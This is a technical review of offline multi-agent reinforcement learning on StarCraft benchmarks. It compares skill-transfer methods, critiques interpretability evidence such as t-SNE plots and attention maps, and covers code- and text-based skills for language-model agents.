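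SD-CQL's ablation comes closer to the right comparison because Wang and colleagues removed skill discovery but kept the values and the cloning loss. However, each test used only one source map, and the benefit of the skill was clear only in transfer from 10m to smaller teams.

The two lines of evidence can both be right, because common skills, next-state prediction and token dropout may all work by stopping the network from relying on details of the source team sizes. If so, each would help a plain network a good deal but add little to a network that already has one of the others. Nobody has tested this by combining HiSSD's skills with STAIRS-Former's token dropout.

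### SMACv2 and new team compositions

On SMACv2, where units and starting positions vary, Jeon and colleagues trained on battles of three, five and ten units a side and tested on seven other sizes from four to twelve, for each of StarCraft's three armies. These are average win rates over medium and medium-replay data:

| Method | Source tasks | Unseen, Terran | Unseen, Protoss | Unseen, Zerg | Unseen, all |
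|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPDeT-m | 9.1% | 7.0% | 8.1% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| ODIS | 12.7% | 13.2% | 11.6% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| HiSSD | 25.1% | 25.1% | 28.5% | 18.8% | 24.1% |
| STAIRS-Former | 31.0% | 32.3% | 32.8% | 25.0% | 30.0% |

STAIRS-Former leads HiSSD by six points on unseen tasks, again without using skills. But HiSSD, too, loses only one point between source and unseen tasks, so the lead comes from learning more from the recordings, not from better transfer. The medium team whose play was recorded won 40% to 44% of its battles. After training on those recordings, STAIRS-Former won less often than that team on all nine source tasks. The results don't include behavior cloning, so it's unknown whether plain copying would have done as well.

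A test on the simulated running robot has the same weakness, but more severely. Jeon and colleagues divided the robot's six joints among different numbers of agents, from one agent controlling all six to six agents controlling one each. STAIRS-Former's average return was 759, compared with 331 for ODIS. But the recorded policies had earned between 4,077 and 5,074, and STAIRS-Former reached at most 1,459 even on the source tasks. When a method has barely learned the training tasks, its results on new ones are weak evidence about transfer. The comparison also left out HiSSD, which Jeon and colleagues considered too complex to adapt.

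Pimentel, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Conditioned Diffusion for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat each mix of unit types as a task and test on mixes absent from the training data. Their method, GCD, has no skill module. Each agent plans a short sequence of its own future observations by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, a technique called diffusion. A smaller network then infers which action leads from the current observation to the next planned one. While planning, agents exchange messages with their neighbours, and the messages steer the plan through

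$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(x, \varnothing) + \omega\,\big[\epsilon(x, (z, R)) - \epsilon(x, \varnothing)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the noisy plan and each $\epsilon$ is an estimate of the noise to remove. The second estimate uses the combined messages $z$ and a target return $R$, while the first has a blank in their place. $\omega$ controls how strongly $z$ and $R$ affect the plan.

On unseen team compositions, GCD's average win rate was between 7.4% and 221.4% higher than those of decentralised baselines. These gains are relative, so they are hard to compare with a lead of six points. A gain of about 220% could be a rise from 10% to 32% or from 2% to 6.4%. GCD's agents also communicate during battle, which ordinary decentralised execution rules out, so part of the gain may come from this extra information and part from the diffusion model. Pimentel and colleagues argue that ODIS and HiSSD are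 inflexible because they divide behaviour into skills in advance. GCD adapts to new teams without doing this, but the result doesn't test whether the division is what limits ODIS and HiSSD.

### The missing experiment

The decisive experiment would train three versions of one agent. All three would use the same token-based network, token dropout, value loss and cloning term, and differ only as follows:

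| Version | What the action network receives | Does the encoder learn to predict the next observation? |
|---|---|---|
| Skills on | the learned skill code | yes |
| Prediction only | a constant vector of the same length | yes |
| Skills off | a constant vector of the same length | no |

In the prediction-only version, the encoder and the action network must share their early layers for the prediction to affect the actions. A skill like SD-CQL's is the natural choice because it can be learned from a single source task and needs no full-state encoder.

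Each version would then train on one, two, four and eight source maps. The total number of recorded battles should stay fixed at, say, 2,000 (250 per map with eight maps), to separate the effect of more tasks from the effect of more data. Expert recordings exist for five marine maps: 3m, 5m, 10m, 5m6m and 9m10m. The experimenter would need to record three more, such as 7m, 11m12m and 6m8m. Because 6m8m has two extra enemies, the largest training set would at least include the kind of disadvantage under which every method fails in 10m12m.

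Because the maps' resemblance to the test map matters as well as their number, the experimenter should draw three different sets of maps at each of the smaller sizes. With the single set of eight, that makes ten sets. Running three versions with five seeds each on every set takes 150 runs. Jeon and colleagues needed about four hours on one graphics card for 50,000 training steps, so the experiment would take around 25 days on one card, plus the time to make the new recordings.

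An experiment could tune settings on 6m and 7m8m, then test the final policies on 4m, 8m, 12m, 8m9m, 10m12m and 13m15m, with cloning as a control and a policy trained on each test map as a ceiling. The main measurement would be the gain from skills on the test maps minus the gain on the source maps.

Existing theories disagree about how the gain from skills should change with the number of source maps. Wang and colleagues present skills as a way to make do with few source tasks, so the gain should be largest with one or two maps and shrink as more are added. ODIS assumes that skills capture what several tasks have in common, which predicts little gain from one map and more from four. If the version with only prediction does as well as the version with skills, the gain comes from the prediction loss. Repeating the experiment with medium-expert recordings would double the number of runs, but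 codes have the most to contribute there because they could help the network keep two styles of play apart.

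## Testing whether people can understand the skills

Skill names such as "retreat" and "attack" suggest that an operator could predict what twelve marines will do before sending them into a battle they have never fought. A high win rate doesn't show that the operator can, because a team can also win with skill codes that mean nothing to a person.

Researchers who present skills as understandable often run three claims together: that the skills form groups, that a person can name the groups, and that the names predict what agents will do in a new task. Any of these can hold without the next. Imagine a skill code A that marines learned in 3m:

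| Claim | What is true of code A if the claim holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The skills form groups | Marines that use A have similar skill vectors | The group disappears under other plot settings |
| A person can name the group | Observers who cannot see the codes mostly call the behaviour "retreat" | Observers disagree, or label A and B alike |
| The name predicts behaviour in a new task | Marines forced to use A in 12m usually move away from the enemy | They do so no more often than marines forced to use B |

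The operator needs the prediction. Most of the published evidence is about the groups.

### Groups on a t-SNE plot

HiSSD and SD-CQL represent each skill as a vector and use t-SNE to plot these vectors in two dimensions. t-SNE converts the distances between vectors into probabilities that they are neighbours, then moves the plotted points until their distances give similar probabilities. It does this by minimising a KL divergence, which is large when true neighbours are plotted far apart but rises little when distant vectors are plotted close together. Similar skills therefore usually appear close together, but dissimilar skills may too. The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them mean little, because t-SNE also adjusts its scale to how crowded each vector's surroundings are.

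Liu and colleagues ran HiSSD on the maps 3m, 4m, 5m, 10m and 12m, divided the battles into four time windows and plotted the skills in each. The common skills formed several clusters, each containing skills from different maps. Shared skills should look like this, but nobody identified what each cluster represents. A marine in 3m and a marine in 12m could fall into the same cluster because both are retreating, both are unhurt or neither can see an enemy.

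The mixture also doesn't prove that common skills contain no information about the map, since t-SNE can place dissimilar points close together. A more direct test would train a simple classifier to predict the map from the full skill vector. With five equally common maps, random guessing is right 20% of the time, so 60% accuracy would mean the vectors contain a good deal of task information that the plot doesn't show.

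The task-specific skills separated for 3m, 4m and 5m but overlapped for 10m and 12m. Liu and colleagues conclude that HiSSD has difficulty capturing the differences between large maps. This isn't surprising, because the largest source battle in either marine task set has only nine or ten marines a side, so HiSSD was never trained to separate 10m from 12m. They also report that the maps move closer together in later time windows, which they attribute to casualties turning large battles into smaller ones. This explanation is plausible, but distances on a t-SNE plot are weak support for it. A proper test would compare the original vectors from 12m battles that have five survivors with those from the start of 5m.

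Even where the task-specific skills form distinct clusters, the obvious name for each cluster is the size of the battle, which is little help in predicting what a marine will do next.

The plots can still reveal possible problems, such as the overlap between 10m and 12m, which suggests a weakness in HiSSD. A researcher can quickly check such a plot by redrawing it with several neighbourhood sizes and random starts, and by counting neighbours in the original vectors, for example by measuring what share of the ten skills nearest to each 12m skill come from smaller maps.

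### "Retreat" and "attack" in 12m

Wang and colleagues go further and name SD-CQL's skills. To show that "retreat" and "attack" carried over from 3m to 12m, they recorded one battle in each map and plotted the marines' skills. The retreat and attack clusters each contained points from both maps. The attack skill covered both advancing and firing, so the skills are not copies of single actions, though this evidence comes from one battle.

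The 3m battle lasted about 20 steps and the 12m battle more than 150. To balance the two, Wang and colleagues cut the longer recording to the length of the shorter one. The plot therefore shows at most about 60 points from 3m and 240 from 12m, and omits more than four-fifths of the 12m battle. They describe many of the omitted steps as irrelevant, but a skill's meaning could have changed during them.

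It is also unclear how they decided which points to label "retreat". Someone who names the clusters while watching the replay can easily make the names fit what they see. The names for the roles in ROMA and RODE also came from watching replays. The labels may describe the marines' situation instead of their behaviour. An encoder computes the skill from what the marine observes, including its own health, so the two clusters could be "wounded" and "unhurt". Wounded marines would then retreat whether or not the skill had any influence.

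In SD-CQL, the network that estimates the values of moving and stopping could well learn to ignore the skill $z$. This network also receives the marine's own vector $E_0$, and $z$ is a linear function of $E_0$, so the skill gives it no new information. The plot would look the same whether or not the network used the skill.

Win rates in 12m don't settle the question. Removing only skill discovery lowered SD-CQL's win rate there from 30.6% to 7.5%, but removing both skill discovery and the cloning loss lowered it only to 27.5%.

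### Kiting and focus fire on an attention map

STAIRS-Former has no skill codes, so Jeon and colleagues look for tactics in its attention weights. They map the attention of three marines during a 3m battle. At the start, each marine attends mainly to its own token. By step 4, the two marines that have met the enemy attend to enemy tokens, and the third relies on itself and its history. At step 8, the other marines also attend to marine 0, which is badly hurt, and at step 9 marine 0 withdraws. The researchers interpret this as kiting, in which a unit shoots, retreats out of reach and returns to shoot again. In another 3m battle, all three marines attend to the same enemy at step 8 and quickly kill it. The researchers interpret this as focus fire.

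The two battles show why interpreting a single map is not enough to explain the marines' behavior. They look almost identical until step 4. In the first, marine 0 retreats, which the researchers attribute to its low health. In the second, marine 0 stays in the fight and dies. Someone who had learned from the first battle that "the weakest marine withdraws" would have predicted the second incorrectly.

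An attention map can also mislead because it shows only a token's weight, while the token's influence depends on that weight multiplied by its value vector. A wounded ally with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.06. An enemy with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 3 contributes 0.3, five times as much, although it looks far less important on the map. STAIRS-Former also runs three rounds of attention, and after the first, the token for enemy 2 already contains information about other units. A high weight on that token in a later round is therefore not attention to enemy 2 alone.

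Because each attack value comes from its target's token, the last round's weights in the enemy's row feed into the value of attacking that enemy, while those in the marine's own row feed into the values of moving and stopping. Focus fire may therefore show up in the enemy's row rather than the marine's own.

Good play doesn't depend on sharp attention either. HiSSD, whose attention maps are nearly uniform, matched STAIRS-Former on Marine-Easy with expert recordings. A team may even focus its fire without any sign of it in the attention maps.

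Defenders of attention maps have two good replies. First, the weights are part of the calculation that produces the action, not an explanation added afterwards, and a token with a weight of zero passes on nothing in that round. Second, the choice of battles does not explain the sharper attention. Jeon and colleagues found similar patterns in 4m, 5m and 8m9m. When they averaged the maps over whole battles, STAIRS-Former still concentrated more on particular tokens than HiSSD did, though less strikingly than in single steps.

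These replies justify using an attention map to form a hypothesis. The researcher can test it by blocking attention to enemy 2 and checking whether the marines switch targets, then blocking attention to a token with a low weight as a control. If both changes have the same effect, the map does not explain the choice of target.

### A test that could fail

A stronger test for named skills starts with people labeling clips of behavior without seeing which skill the agent was using. The researcher records battles on the source tasks, cuts them into short clips of one marine each, and asks at least two people to label every clip from a fixed list such as "retreat", "attack", "hold" and "other". Each label needs a written definition. For example, "retreat" could mean that the marine ends the clip farther from the nearest enemy than it began.

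Raw agreement between observers can be misleading if one label is very common. Suppose two observers each call 80% of the clips "attack" and agree on 80% of all clips. By chance alone they would agree on $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: $(0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.375$. That is modest, so the label definitions would need work before anyone compared the labels with the codes.

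The researcher then matches codes to labels and writes a prediction, such as "marines with code A retreat and marines with code B do not". The decisive test is to assign A or B at random to marines in comparable situations, regardless of which code the coordination policy would have selected, and have new observers label what happens.

An example shows why forcing is necessary. Suppose the decoder ignores the code, and marines retreat 95% of the time when wounded and 5% when not. Half the marines are wounded. The coordination policy gives code A to 95% of the wounded and 5% of the others, and code B to the rest. In ordinary play, marines with A then retreat 90.5% of the time and marines with B 9.5%, so A looks like a "retreat" skill. If the researcher assigns the codes at random, marines retreat 50% of the time under both.

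To force a skill in ODIS, the researcher chooses a code from the list. In SD-CQL or HiSSD, the researcher must insert a vector, perhaps one that another marine produced in a similar situation. That vector may not fit the receiving marine's observations, and the mismatch alone could cause odd behaviour. A good control is to swap in a vector from the same cluster as the marine's own, which should change its behaviour very little.

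Mutual information measures how much the code reveals about the behaviour:

$$I(Z;B) = H(B) - H(B \mid Z).$$

Here $Z$ is the code, $B$ is whether the marine retreats, and $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. Suppose the researcher uses codes A and B equally often in 3m, and marines retreat 90% of the time under A and 10% under B. Without the code, a retreat has a 50% chance, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the code reduces the uncertainty to $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47$ bits. The code therefore provides 0.53 bits of information about whether the marine retreats.

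The last part of the test repeats the forcing on an unseen task such as 12m, without changing the names. These are some possible results:

| Result | Retreat under A | Retreat under B | Mutual information | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| 12m, the name carries over | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| 12m, the name mostly fails | 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits | 60% |
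| 12m, the meaning reverses | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits | 10% |

In the third case, the code has lost about 95% of its information about retreating. In the fourth case, the code is as informative as before, but an operator who trusts the name would be wrong nine times out of ten. This could happen if code A meant "move west" and the enemy in 12m stood to the west. Mutual information doesn't reveal this error, so a report should also give the share of correct predictions.

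The sample must also be large enough, because two unrelated yes-or-no quantities appear to share about $0.72/N$ bits on average in a sample of $N$ clips. With 25 clips that is 0.03 bits, the same as in the third case, so a code with no effect would look like one with a weak effect. With 500 clips it is about 0.001 bits. The clips should come from many battles, because neighbouring steps of one battle are nearly identical.

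### Skills written as code

A different approach makes the skill itself readable. *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Li, Zhao and Pajarinen, 2026) presents COMPASS, in which a vision-language model controls each unit by writing and choosing short Python programs. The model uses screenshots and text descriptions of the battle to choose a small task, such as covering an ally, then searches a library for a skill whose description matches. If none fits, it writes a new one. It also evaluates how the last skill performed and revises it. For example, after classifying a skill for covering with stalkers as too passive, it added a more aggressive version.

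Each skill has one function that scores possible targets and another that controls movement. The published code for focus fire multiplies an enemy's score by 1.2 for every ally already attacking it, so an enemy with a base score of 10 and three attackers reaches 17.3 and ranks above an enemy with a score of 15 that no ally is attacking.

A reader can predict a problem in larger teams from that rule alone. If eleven allies are already shooting at the first enemy, its score is 74, so the twelfth unit will almost certainly join them. Unless another part of the program limits the bonus, the team will overkill. A t-SNE plot of a learned skill doesn't allow such a specific prediction about a battle that hasn't been run.

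Li and colleagues tested COMPASS on SMACv2, with five units against five and five against six. They started the library from more than 300 recorded five-a-side battles by MAPPO agents, which the model turned into programs. They also measured the starting library alone, before the model added any skills during play. Comparing it with MAPPO gives a rough estimate of what is lost when learned behaviour becomes readable code. The win rates below are for COMPASS with GPT-4o mini:

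| Battle | MAPPO | Starting library alone | Full COMPASS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 32% | 35% | 57% | 39% |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 36% | 24% | 39% | 38% |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 27% | 6% | 16% | 39% |
| Protoss, 5 against 6 | 4% | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| Terran, 5 against 6 | 7% | 6% | 10% | 7% |
| Zerg, 5 against 6 | 13% | 2% | 3% | 18% |

In the even battles, the translation into code did not lower performance with the Protoss army, but lowered it by 12 points with the Terran and 21 with the Zerg. Writing new skills during play more than made up the loss for Terran but not for Zerg.

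The comparison probably understates how much performance is lost by writing skills as programs, because COMPASS units share what they see, unlike MAPPO's. Sharing is especially valuable in these battles because only the first unit to spot an enemy can keep seeing it. Without sharing, COMPASS's win rate in the even Protoss battle fell from 57% to 6%. However, GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and current models would probably write better programs.

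Li and colleagues attribute the poor Zerg results to slow decision-making. Zerglings and banelings fight at close range and need constant adjustment, but the model makes a new decision only every 10 to 20 steps. This may be part of the reason, although the programs can react between decisions. The researchers tested different intervals only in the even Protoss battle, where deciding every 10 steps did no better than every 20, and deciding every 40 lowered the win rate to 40%. The quality of the Zerg programs may also matter, since the starting library's win rate was only 6%.

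Readable skills also take far more compute to run than STAIRS-Former's small network. A battle of about 60 steps uses roughly 80,000 tokens per unit, or 400,000 for a team of five.

The five-against-six battles come closest to testing transfer here, because the starting library came only from battles between teams of equal size. COMPASS led the other methods in two of the three, but it won at most 10% of its battles in each. The results are therefore much better evidence that readable code can compete in a familiar kind of battle than that readable skills transfer well.

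### One principle, two programs

Code is hard to share between agents with different sensors or controls. A program that needs every teammate's position won't work on a robot that cannot see its teammates. In *RELIC* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026), agents instead exchange strategies as short pieces of text, and each agent turns the text into its own program.

Each agent in RELIC keeps a private collection of programs. A language model proposes a change to one agent's program, and a central coordinator runs the new version with its teammates' unchanged programs. If the team's score rises, the new version replaces the old one. After each batch of tasks, the model condenses the agent's most successful new program into a principle, such as passing a task to a less busy teammate that is clearly faster at it. Other agents may adapt the principle to their own inputs. The coordinator keeps a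 shared collection of principles and favours those that improve the team when other agents use them.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on routing, scheduling and similar planning problems and report consistent benefits across task types and language models. They did not test it on StarCraft, so the results cannot be compared with those of COMPASS. The agents do not share their programs with one another, but the coordinator can run all of them, and the principles openly reveal strategy. The researchers state that this arrangement does not formally guarantee privacy.

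Agents that follow the same principle may still behave differently. Suppose two agents follow the simpler principle "pass a task on if a teammate is much less busy", where "much" means at least two fewer tasks. Agent 1 can see every teammate's queue, while agent 2 can see only its own queue and the team's average. Each has five tasks, and its two teammates have one and nine. Agent 1 passes a task on because one teammate has only one task. Agent 2 keeps its task because the team's average is also five. Both agents' programs are reasonable versions of the principle, so a person who has read only the principle can't tell which agent will pass a task on.

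When a language model revises a program to follow a principle, it may also improve something unrelated, so a better team score doesn't prove that the program follows the principle. A useful control is to give some agents a randomly chosen principle and compare the gains. If a random principle helps as much, the improvement came from the revision and not from the principle.

### Does the agent follow the text?

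Code comes closest to guaranteeing that what a person reads matches what the unit does, because the program they read is the one that controls it. Its name or description can still mislead. COMPASS finds skills through their descriptions, so an aggressive description of a cautious program would mislead both the model and a human reader. A program may also run in a situation it was not written for. When Li and colleagues switched off communication, units often received no information about enemies that their teammates could see. Their programs then moved them towards allies or chose random actions, whereas someone who had read only the targeting function would have expected focus fire.

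In many teams of language-model agents, skills are written instructions that a model reads before it acts. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of these instructions. One agent attempts tasks, another studies its failures and proposes a skill, and a third writes the skill as a folder with instructions and sometimes scripts. EvoSkill keeps a skill only if it ranks among the best versions on a separate set of validation questions. Three agents build the skills, but only one carries out the tasks, so the results concern skill transfer and not coordination within a team.

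One skill EvoSkill found tells the agent to keep searching and to check several sources before it answers. It came from SealQA, a set of questions on which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. The full method raised accuracy on SealQA from 26.6% to 38.7%. The researchers then used this skill, unedited, on another set of search questions, BrowseComp. Accuracy on 128 questions rose from 43.5% to 48.8%, or about seven more correct answers. If the two scores vary independently, the difference has a standard error of about six points, so the gain could easily be chance.

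The accuracy figures also don't show whether the agent obeyed the instructions. It might have answered better because the longer prompt made it generally more careful. A researcher could check this in the search logs by counting how many sources the agent consulted before each answer, with and without the skill, then changing the text to require a single search and counting again. If the agent follows the skill, it should search less after the change, even though its accuracy will probably fall.
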